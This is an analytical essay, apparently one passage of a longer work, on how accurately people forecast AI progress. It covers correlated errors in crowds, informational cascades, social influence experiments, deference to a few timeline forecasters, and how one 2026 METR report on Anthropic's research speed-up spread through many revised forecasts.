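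These findings partly reflect different scoring methods. If a leader predicts an event "by the end of 2025" and it happens in March 2026, the prediction is wrong on a yes-or-no test but only slightly early on Todd's measure. Choosing famous claims also favours bold ones, whereas LEAP asks all its members the same questions, so it is better evidence of what a whole group expects. No comparable record exists for company leaders, and Todd's judgement of them is an impression.

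Even Todd's generous rule would matter over longer periods. If "six months" means six to 18 months, then by the same ratio "five years" means five to 15 years.

### The mathematics that forecasters missed

The largest error was in a forecast about mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd.

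AI reached that point almost three decades sooner. In July 2026 it settled the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about reversing polynomial formulas. Roytburg (2026) reported this in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* as the latest in a series of such results. In September OpenAI published its AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

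Armstrong and Sotala had explained in 2012 why such events are hard to date. They distinguished insight from "grind", meaning work that mostly needs time and money. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They thought forecasts of insight would need much wider error bars than forecasts of grind.

Other groups had expected such results earlier than the surveyed researchers, but not this early. In summer 2025, LEAP experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave 7% by December 2027, partly from a belief that new discoveries would be much harder for AI than difficult problems with known answers.

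The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered. The question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so it may stay open for years after an AI produces a correct proof.

The LEAP experts' 10% forecast scores 0.81. One in ten of the events that well-calibrated forecasters put at 10% will happen, so this miss alone doesn't show that the panel was badly calibrated. But it does favour anyone who gave a higher probability. A forecaster who said 50% gave the outcome five times the probability that the panel did, and deserves correspondingly more credit.

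The researchers' median estimate of 2054 is harder to score because it doesn't show what chance they gave to 2026. They might have given it 5% or almost nothing. Organisers who want to learn from early surprises therefore need to publish the early part of the distribution as well as the median.

### From short-range scores to long-range dates

LEAP's experts put AGI at 2050, if it comes this century, but progress on several benchmarks has been faster than they expected. How far people should move their dates for human-level AI earlier, if at all, depends on what kind of error the experts made.

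AI reached the FrontierMath level in Todd's 2030 forecast in little more than one year, instead of about five. If forecasters overestimate every wait by a factor of five, correcting LEAP's estimate of 24 years from 2026 moves the arrival of AGI to around 2031. If their dates are instead always about four years too late, the correction moves it only to 2046. Both corrections fit the FrontierMath result equally well. Progress may also be faster in mathematics than in most of the work that counts towards AGI, because a computer can often check the answer.

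Economic forecasts have been wrong in different ways from benchmark forecasts. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now, but AI companies' revenue beat most forecasts. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. High revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but revenue can rise a long way before national statistics change much.

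Two people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree by decades about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects a much longer wait because he trusts benchmarks less as a guide to real work. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

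In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of long-term catastrophic risks, including those from AI. Selecting the most accurate quarter of forecasters would therefore not have settled the dispute about which risks are serious.

There have also been fewer independent tests than the number of questions suggests. A single improvement in training can raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use together, so a forecaster who missed it will be wrong about all of them. If n questions have errors with a typical correlation of r, they provide about as much information about a forecaster's general bias as this many independent questions:

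n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the results of 20 questions have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, they carry about as much information as 1.9 independent questions. The true correlation is unknown, but most of the results from 2025 and 2026 came out as they did because the faster trend of 2024 continued. Forecasters who expected that were right on many questions for the same reason.

That trend could end if investment stops growing or the remaining tasks are harder to train for. Earlier forecasters often made the opposite mistake and expected human-level AI too soon. All six of the predictions from before 1980 in AI Impacts' collection put it less than 30 years away, and the promised complete brain simulations didn't arrive either. Although a forecaster who expected delays because of those failures would have done badly in 2025, always expecting early arrival could also lead to bad forecasts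 in 2030.

According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but nobody knows how quickly their accuracy declines on less familiar kinds, such as what would happen if some other event occurred. Most AI timelines are conditional in this way, and they look much further ahead than the questions on which people or AI systems have proved accurate.

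More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists gave it 9%.

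## Why agreement among connected people is weaker evidence

Averaging forecasts works best when people's errors are independent. When the errors are partly shared, as they may have been among the 35 people in the 2011 Oxford poll, asking more people helps much less.

### How shared errors limit a group

Suppose each person's error has one part that is common to the whole group and another that is the person's own. Let σ² be the variance of a person's total error, so that σ is its typical size, and let ρ be the share of that variance that comes from the common part. Then ρ is also the correlation between any two people's errors. Averaging n forecasts leaves the common part as it was and divides the variance of the individual part by n:

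variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

With independent errors the variance would be σ²/n. Comparing the two gives the number of independent forecasters whose average would be equally accurate, by the same formula as for benchmark questions with correlated results:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the typical error is 20 years and ρ is 0.3, groups of different sizes perform as follows:

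| People asked | Effective number | Typical error of their average | The same if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 years | 20 years |
| 10 | 2.7 | 12.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 35 | 3.1 | 11.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 2,778 | 3.3 | 11.0 years | 0.4 years |

The 35 people in Oxford would count as about three independent people, and the 2,778 in Grace and colleagues' survey would count as only slightly more. However many people the organiser asks, the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which here is 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed more generally, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that dependent sources of information are together worth a smaller number of independent ones.

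One outsider whose errors were unrelated to the group's would add far more information than another member. Adding that person to the 35 could raise the effective number from 3.1 to 4.1, but only if the organiser gave the outsider nearly a quarter of the total weight. If all 36 people were weighted equally, the effective number would rise only to 3.3.

An analyst can't detect the common error from the answers, because it moves all of them by the same amount. In the example, the 35 dates would typically have a standard deviation of about 17 years. An analyst who assumed independence would divide that by the square root of 35 and report a margin of about 3 years, when the true typical error is 11 years.

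Nobody knows ρ for forecasts of human-level AI, because there are no past cases to measure it on. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for members of human crowds. At 0.1, the 35 people in Oxford would count as about eight independent people.

### Copying in turn

People who start with independent information can still make the same mistake. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly and nobody cares about fitting in.

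Suppose a group is predicting whether emulation or AI will come first. At the start, both answers seem equally likely. Each person has a private clue that points to the right answer two times in three. They speak in turn, and each hears the earlier answers but not the clues behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own clue.

The first person gives the answer their clue suggests. The second does the same, because a clue that contradicts the first answer would only balance it, not outweigh it. If the first two agree, the third person knows of two clues on one side and has at most one on the other, so they copy the first two whatever their own clue suggests. The fourth person knows the third would have copied anyway, so they learn nothing from that answer and copy too, as does everyone after them. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade,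 in which people's actions no longer depend on their private information. If the first two disagree, their clues cancel out, and the third person is in the same position as the first.

For any such pair, the chance is 4/9 that both clues are right, 1/9 that both are wrong, and 4/9 that they disagree. One in five of the pairs that agree is therefore wrong, so the group settles on the wrong answer 20% of the time. By the time ten people have spoken, there is a 98% chance that a cascade has begun. If 35 people instead wrote down what their own clues suggested, the majority answer would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

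In Bikhchandani and colleagues' own version, people who find the evidence balanced toss a coin. The second person's answer is then weaker evidence of their clue, and the group is wrong about 29% of the time.

A cascade also makes a group look much more certain than it should be. If 35 people each answered from their own clue and all agreed, the odds in favour of their answer would be about 34 billion to one. When they agree because of a cascade, their answers reflect a lead of only two clues, and the odds are four to one.

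Because so little information supports a cascade, a small piece of public news can end it. If people could also hear each other's clues, and not only their answers, a long enough run of contrary clues would change the group's mind.

The model fits a choice between two options better than a timeline. Suppose the third person had to give a probability that AI comes first after hearing two people choose AI. They would say 89% if their own clue also favoured AI and 67% if it favoured emulation, so careful listeners could work out the clue and no information would be lost. Cascades are therefore more likely when people vote aloud in turn on which technology comes first than when they state probabilities. In practice, people round their numbers and don't know who has copied whom, so some information will probably be lost either way.

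### What happens when people see each other's answers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues tested social influence on questions with known answers. They divided 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12. Each student sat alone at a computer and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had registered in 2006. Students estimated each answer five times and earned money for every estimate that came close. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's previous answers for another two, and nothing for the remaining two.

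Students who saw other people's answers moved closer together, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate. As the answers converged, the true value tended to end up closer to the edge of the group's range, and sometimes outside it. These students still became more confident than those who had not seen other people's answers.

The average that participants saw was often a poor guide. On the question about murders, the correct answer was 198 and the median first answer was 170, but a few very high guesses raised the mean to 838. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean to judge the groups because it is less sensitive to such guesses.

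A simple identity, the diversity prediction theorem, explains how a group can converge without improving:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of their mean + variance of their answers

Suppose three people forecast an event that eventually happens in 2040. They give one set of dates, hear each other's answers, and then revise:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2035, 2045, 2070 | 2048, 2050, 2052 |
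| Mean date | 2050 | 2050 |
| Squared error of the mean | 100 | 100 |
| Variance of the answers | 217 | 3 |
| Average squared error of individuals | 317 | 103 |

The individuals' average squared error has fallen by two-thirds, although two of the three are now further from the truth. The mean is still ten years late. The range of answers included 2040 before the discussion, but the earliest answer is now 2048. A government that relied on the new range would be unprepared when the event happened.

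Researchers have disagreed about which of these changes matters most. Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, pointed out that seeing other answers made the students in Zurich more accurate on average. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed, but argued that this was compatible with "collective tunnel vision". Someone who asks a panel for advice will probably assume that the truth lies between its members' answers, and social influence makes that assumption less reliable.

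A larger experiment, published by Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in 2017, found that influence could also improve the group's estimate. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes it in detail. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food or the number of sweets in a jar. Most participants joined networks of 40. After giving their own estimate, they twice saw the average answer of the people they were connected to and revised their estimate.

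In decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of connections, the spread of answers fell by 43% and the average individual error by 23% across 13 trials. The error of the group's median fell by 12% and the error of its mean by 10%. In a control condition, people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. Their individual accuracy improved by only 3%, and their group estimates did not improve significantly.

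The group estimates improved because people who started closer to the truth changed their answers less. Everyone else moved towards them, so the accurate people gained influence without anyone knowing who they were. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* had found the same tendency in its reanalysis of the Zurich data. Becker also argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size.

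Even this favourable result makes a group's range harder to trust. Before people saw each other's answers, the error of the mean was about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the answers. Afterwards it was about 1.1 times, because the spread had shrunk by a much larger proportion than the error.

In centralised networks, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anybody else, and the group's estimates moved towards that person's. The error of the group's mean fell by 43% when the central person's first estimate would pull the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it would pull the group away. On average, influence did not reliably help or harm these groups.

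In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants to try to reconcile the conflicting findings. They found that the effect of influence depended on how people's first answers were distributed. When a few answers were enormous, as with the Swiss murders, groups whose members influenced each other unequally tended to produce better averages, because the wildest guesses counted for less. When the first answers looked more like a bell curve, equal influence was better.

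Forecasts of AI often include a few very late dates, so discussion might improve their mean in the same way. An organiser who takes the median has less to gain from discussion, because the median already removes most of the effect of those dates. The experiments also used questions about things that already existed, such as sweets in a jar. The improvement in Becker's networks depended on accurate people sticking to their estimates, and people may be less able to tell how accurate they are about an event decades away.

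### Discussion among like-minded people

Participants in these experiments exchanged only numbers. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) studied people who talked to each other. They brought 63 Colorado citizens together in small groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and the others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one.

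Discussion made the liberals in Boulder more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives in Colorado Springs more conservative. People within each group also ended up closer to each other. The greater agreement that followed careful discussion in Boulder might have looked like progress to someone who hadn't seen the Colorado Springs groups discuss the same issues and move the other way.

The experiment shows that people can become more extreme and more united when they hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour. A group that expects AI soon could move to even earlier dates in this way, and a group of sceptics to later ones, without either learning anything new about AI. The experiment can't show that discussion made anyone less accurate, because its questions were largely about policy and values.

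### When people ought to agree

Agreement can also be a sign that people have understood the evidence. Astronomers agree on the date of the next solar eclipse because they use the same observations and the same laws of motion. Adding astronomers who had never seen the observations wouldn't improve the forecast. Likewise, if the published evidence shows that AI will arrive soon, then everyone who reads it carefully should expect AI soon. Discounting their forecasts because they had read the same papers would mean rejecting a correct conclusion, and a panel with a wider range of opinions might just include more people who hadn't read the evidence.

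This objection is right about answers, but ρ measures the correlation between *errors*. If the shared evidence is good enough, σ becomes so small that correlation between the remaining errors hardly matters. For example, astronomers' errors in predicting an eclipse may be almost perfectly correlated, but they are tiny.

When the shared evidence is weaker, its effect on the group's average depends on how much it lowers each person's typical error (σ) and how much it raises the correlation between their errors (ρ). Suppose 35 people have typical errors of 20 years with a correlation of 0.1, so the typical error of their average is about 7 years. They then read the same detailed report, which cuts their typical error to 8 years but raises the correlation to 0.8. Each person is now two and a half times as accurate, but the typical error of the average is still about 7 years. In a large group,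 the error of the average is roughly σ√ρ, so sharing evidence helps the group only if it lowers σ√ρ.

Once the 35 people had read the report, they would count as only 1.2 independent forecasters. Their view would still be useful, because any one of them would then forecast almost as well as the whole group did before. But an observer should treat them as one well-informed person, and shouldn't become more confident because 35 people say the same thing.

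### What helps a person and what helps the average

Deference means moving your estimate towards someone else's because they hold it. It is often the best way for an individual to become more accurate, and it can help the group too. Suppose a group has ten members whose errors are independent. One is an expert with a typical error of 5 years, and the other nine have typical errors of 20 years. The group could produce its forecast in several ways:

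| Method | Typical error of an ordinary member | Typical error of the group's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers independently, and all answers count equally | 20 years | 6 years |
| Everyone copies the expert | 5 years | 5 years |
| Everyone answers independently, and the expert's answer gets 64% of the weight | 20 years | 4 years |
| Everyone copies an ordinary member by mistake | 20 years | 20 years |

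If the nine ordinary members copy the expert, each becomes four times as accurate, and the group's forecast is slightly more accurate than a simple average of everyone's own answers. The most accurate forecast combines the expert's answer with those of the other nine, giving each ordinary member's answer 4% of the weight, because each of them knows something the expert doesn't. The organiser can't collect those answers if the members defer to the expert before being asked.

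The interests of the individual and the group therefore conflict. An ordinary member who has to make a decision should rely heavily on the expert, but an organiser who wants the best forecast needs to know what that member thought before hearing from the expert. The organiser also needs to know whether the supposed expert is one, because the group does worst when it defers to the wrong person.

National Geographic's *Knowledgeable individuals protect the wisdom of crowds* describes an experiment by a researcher named King. Random information about other people's guesses made a crowd less accurate, but its median recovered when King told people the best guess so far. King could do that only because the correct answer was already known. Nobody can yet identify the best guess about when human-level AI will arrive, and accuracy on short-range questions is only weak evidence of whose guess is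 best.

People who defer also make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. If nine people copy one expert and a survey reports that all ten agree, a reader may treat the result as ten independent opinions. Other people may then defer to the apparent consensus, which makes it look even stronger.

### Consulting the same language models

People can also share errors without talking to each other if they all ask the same AI systems. Spiro argues that when many people consult a few language models before forming a judgement, the number of independent judgements could shrink towards the number of models, however large the crowd, or lower if the models make the same mistakes. The argument is theoretical, but Spiro also measured whether the models share errors and looked for signs that people had absorbed them.

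Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that already had answers. The three models come from different companies, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. By the formula above, three such models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters (Spiro's own figure is 1.3). The correlation was almost the same after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

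Comparing the models' error correlation with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human crowds probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro took the human figures from earlier research rather than calculating them for the same questions. On yes-or-no questions, some correlation is unavoidable because every forecaster's error depends on the same outcome. Two people who answered 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no information. But the three models did share a bias toward overestimating how often the answer would be yes.

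Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found similar evidence outside forecasting. When nine leading language models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, their votes together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

Spiro then tested whether the models had influenced people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but also towards the truth. After allowing for that, a ten-percentage-point gap between the models and the human forecast was associated with a shift of only 0.2 points towards the models, which was not statistically significant.

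This is weak evidence that people are still independent of the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found, and Spiro estimates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions. Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to copy the models. Less experienced people might rely on the models more, and so might forecasters who use today's stronger models.

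Another of Spiro's results suggests that people and models could share errors even if nobody consulted a model. Before ChatGPT, Metaculus forecasters and the models were most biased on largely the same subjects, such as technology. This match may be due to chance, since it rests on only five subjects and disappeared in later questions. But it would make sense if the models had learned from the same articles and discussions that shaped people's views. Someone who checked their forecast against a model would then often be consulting their own sources again.

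If people rely on the same model, their individual estimates could become more accurate while their average becomes less accurate. Suppose 35 people have independent errors of about 20 years, and each moves halfway towards the date given by one model, whose typical error is also 20 years. Each person's typical error falls to about 14 years, so each has a good reason to consult the model. But the typical error of their average rises from about 3 years to 10.

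## How AI timelines spread within a community

Much of the discussion of AI timelines takes place on two connected websites, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and the "rationalists" of LessWrong study how to reason well. Members of both communities often ask each other for a median date. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, a 2022 forum post, argues that few who answer have worked out a date for themselves. It suggests that everything the community knew about timelines may have come from the same ten or so people, while everyone treated each reported date as a separate opinion.

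### Hidden deference

The post describes four possible harms. People may hold their dates too firmly because they think they have more evidence than they do. The community may come to believe it has more or less settled the question because its members keep hearing the same views. Small groups who talk mostly to each other may drift towards the same date for no good reason. And people may choose badly whom to trust, because those who don't mention that they are deferring never have to defend whom they defer to. The post adds that the drift within small groups isn't always bad, because it can be useful for different groups to plan for different dates.

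A simple example shows how much information hidden copying can waste. Suppose 100 people report timelines. Forty of them share one forecaster's date, 20 share a second forecaster's, 10 share a third's, 10 share a fourth's, and the other 20 each worked out their own. If the original forecasts are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the average of all 100 answers is as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

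effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

The shares of the 100 people giving each of the 24 original forecasts are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and, for the other twenty, 0.01 each. The squares of these shares add up to 0.222, so the 100 people count as 1/0.222, or about 4.5, independent people. If everyone had said whose date they were repeating, an organiser could have counted each original forecast once, and the average would have been as good as that of 24 independent people.

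Mistakes that spread this way can also make dates too late. In 2022 many forum users relied on "biological anchors", a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that uses comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI will need. In the comments on the post, one reader objected that the same method would have greatly overestimated the computing power needed for abilities that AI already had, such as vision. Another reader defended the model as the best publicly available, but agreed that its estimates of computing power were many times too high. People who adopted Cotra's date would also have adopted that error, which makes AI seem further away.

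### The 2022 deference survey

Readers of the post could also name, in order, the three people or sources they deferred to most on AI timelines. Anyone could take part. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports the answers of 91 forum users from October 2022.

The two most common answers were Cotra and the respondents' own independent impressions. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo (who later co-wrote *AI 2027*), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named about twice as often as anyone further down the list. Few respondents relied on Metaculus or on Grace and colleagues' surveys of AI researchers. Clarke also tried giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, which changed the order slightly but left the same people at the top.

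Some of the five leading names share assumptions. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano under Open Philanthropy, put Yudkowsky with MIRI, and gave Kokotajlo a separate group, so the five represented about three lines of thought.

A handful of people dominated the answers, as the post's author had suspected, though Clarke found more variety than expected. It is harder to tell how many respondents had views of their own. The basic tally counts people who listed themselves third as well as those who listed themselves first, and respondents could decide for themselves how much reading made a view independent. Clarke thought that people with their own views might have been more eager to respond, partly because the community considers such views "cool". A reader suggested that the survey had measured whom people *claim* to defer to. Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular sources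 deferred to the popular ones, which would mean there was more deference than the survey detected.

The respondents probably don't represent forum users in general, let alone everyone whose decisions depend on AI timelines. They also ranked their sources without weighting them, so someone who took 90% of their view from Cotra looks the same as someone who took 40%. Still, the results persuaded Clarke that a person who talked to enough people about timelines could shift the community's beliefs more than Clarke had thought.

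### Pressures in both directions

A date can also spread because it makes a good story. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that the best forecasts so far have been much better at starting conversations than at reducing ignorance. One example it gives is *AI 2027*, which has reached millions of people, including the vice-president of the United States. A scenario in which little happened before 2050 would be unlikely to reach as many. If half of a community expects AI around 2030 and half around 2050, but people share the early forecasts four times as often, 80% of the forecasts a newcomer sees will be for around 2030.

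Doubters may also have less reason to write. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam wrote his sceptical essay on self-improving AI, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), only after a long private debate with a blog host, who talked him into it and published it on the blog in September 2026. Other doubts presumably stay in private conversations.

The community's membership can also change. People who expect AI soon are more likely to enter the field, and doubters may lose interest and leave. Organisations preparing for early AI may also prefer to hire people who share their expectations. There is little direct evidence of this sorting. Clarke's survey, for example, could only reach people who were still reading the forums. Funding might have a similar effect. In 2022 Cotra and Karnofsky both worked for Open Philanthropy, a major funder of research on AI risk, so a researcher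 who wanted a grant had a practical reason to take their predicted dates seriously. It is unknown whether this changed anyone's forecast.

Other pressures favour later dates. Someone who says that machines may soon outthink humanity risks sounding like a crank, and past predictions about AI have increased that risk. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Funding fell sharply in the 1970s and again around 1990, after such promises failed, and many researchers became reluctant to predict anything.

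An online critic has suggested that this kind of social pressure made early estimates by Cotra and Joe Carlsmith too cautious. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had put the chance of an existential catastrophe at only 5% in a report on AI risk. The critic did not accuse either of dishonesty, but noted that both later changed their estimates in the same direction as the opinion around them. Cotra attributed one such change mainly to further thought and conversations, and less to events in the world. That is consistent with social pressure, but good arguments could have had the same effect.

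The sceptical 2025 post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* criticised people who already expected AI before 2030 for using a single paper, on METR's time horizons, to justify their belief. Time horizons then grew even faster, and a note added to the post in 2026 reads "It looks like I was wrong!" The criticism may still have been partly fair, because a community can depend too heavily on a source that turns out to be right.

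It is unclear which pressures are stronger overall. Forecasts of benchmark results in 2025 and 2026 were mostly too cautious, including those of the person forum users had deferred to most. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra describes a January 2026 forecast of time horizons that seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led many people to change their AI timelines within two weeks. The report covers how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from AI helping with the research.

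*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August to October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with its researchers. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

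The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Brinsa and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, report how much the estimate depends on the analysis:

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times |
| The same, allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
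| Other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks varies | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using unpublished evidence too | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the increase. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

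Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### Who cited what

News coverage sometimes left out METR's qualifications to its estimate. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that Anthropic is developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omits the limitation to well-specified tasks and the range of plausible answers. Two weeks later, the headline of Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) said that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

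The most striking change came from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters share a computer model of AI progress but choose some of its settings individually. They had already revised their dates twice that year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave new dates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* for when a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main reasons were newer time horizons from METR and a shorter estimate of the horizons' doubling time. They also gave a little weight to the views of researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner. In August, Lifland and colleagues added methods based on programmers' productivity and company revenue, and their dates hardly changed.

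METR's report came out on 5 November, and five days later all the project's forecasters said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues called METR's report the biggest influence on the change.

They took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. (Assigning AI 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Their most aggressive forecast from August had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They then estimated the new date in several ways:

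| Method | Date for AI that can replace the best researchers |
|---|---|
| Run the shared model and keep only the simulated futures that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated its research | Late 2027 |
| Extend workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

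These methods are less independent than they look, because the first two depend on METR's estimate and the third uses other data from the same company. The February date also comes from a part of the model that its builders had considered very unlikely three months earlier. They suspected an error in the model but had not yet found it.

Other commentators had begun to respond before the project did. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued the day after METR's report that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers:

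1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, software must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times.
2. Better software comes from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work must be the square of the speed-up in software, or four to nine times.
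3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so by now the speed-up may need to be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff had estimated about 12 times in informal Slack polls, though Brinsa reports that METR treated them as very loose evidence. Cotra wrote that naively extending the trend would imply superintelligence within a year.

Cotra now works at METR, but had no part in the report and had not seen the redacted evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, helped with the modelling for the post. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on the post and published their own revision four days later.

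One of the AI Futures Project's methods was a simple model by Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI progress. A week later Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, announced a "strong update" towards earlier automation of AI research, provided METR's figures could be taken at face value. Mowshowitz presents Christiano's warning of an early AI takeover as another reaction to the report. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, then cited an interview with Christiano as a reason to shorten an already shortened timeline further. By then the evidence had passed from Anthropic to METR, then to Christiano and Häggström.

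A reader who followed all of this would have heard from Cotra, Kokotajlo and Christiano, three of the five people forum users had most often deferred to in 2022. Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind that month is more useful as a separate opinion, because a major reason he gave in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics, where anyone can check the proofs.

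### New evidence, or one source many times over?

The forecasters' response seems sensible. METR had seen data that almost nobody outside Anthropic had, and its result was very unlikely under the AI Futures Project's model. Forecasters who barely moved their dates after such a surprise would be ignoring evidence. The same people had hardly changed their dates in August, when they had less reason to, so they were not simply choosing earlier dates every time they published.

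Some thought the change was overdue and that people who changed their minds in November had not been listening. Mowshowitz (2026) made only minor revisions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), because staff at the leading companies had been saying much the same for months. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its published documentation for a new model.

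But the same history can support the opposite reading. The companies' statements, the documentation and METR's report all describe what was happening inside a few companies, and the most important evidence came from one of them, Anthropic, which decided what METR could see and what the public could read while it was preparing to sell shares. If METR's estimate is too high, the forecasts built on it are probably too early, however many there are.

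The estimate may well be too high, since it falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If AI accounts for 80% of the 1.4 on the same multiplicative scale, it contributes a factor of about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so a result of 1.3 would hardly have been surprising. METR had reasons for preferring a higher figure, but many of them are redacted.

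The later forecasts can also mislead an audience even if every forecaster reasoned well. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance (odds of one to four) that AI will be able to replace the best researchers by the end of 2027. You double the odds because of METR's report, which raises your estimate to 33%. Then you hear that four respected commentators have shortened their timelines because of the report, and you double the odds again for each of them. Your estimate is now 89%, although you have learned about only one set of measurements.

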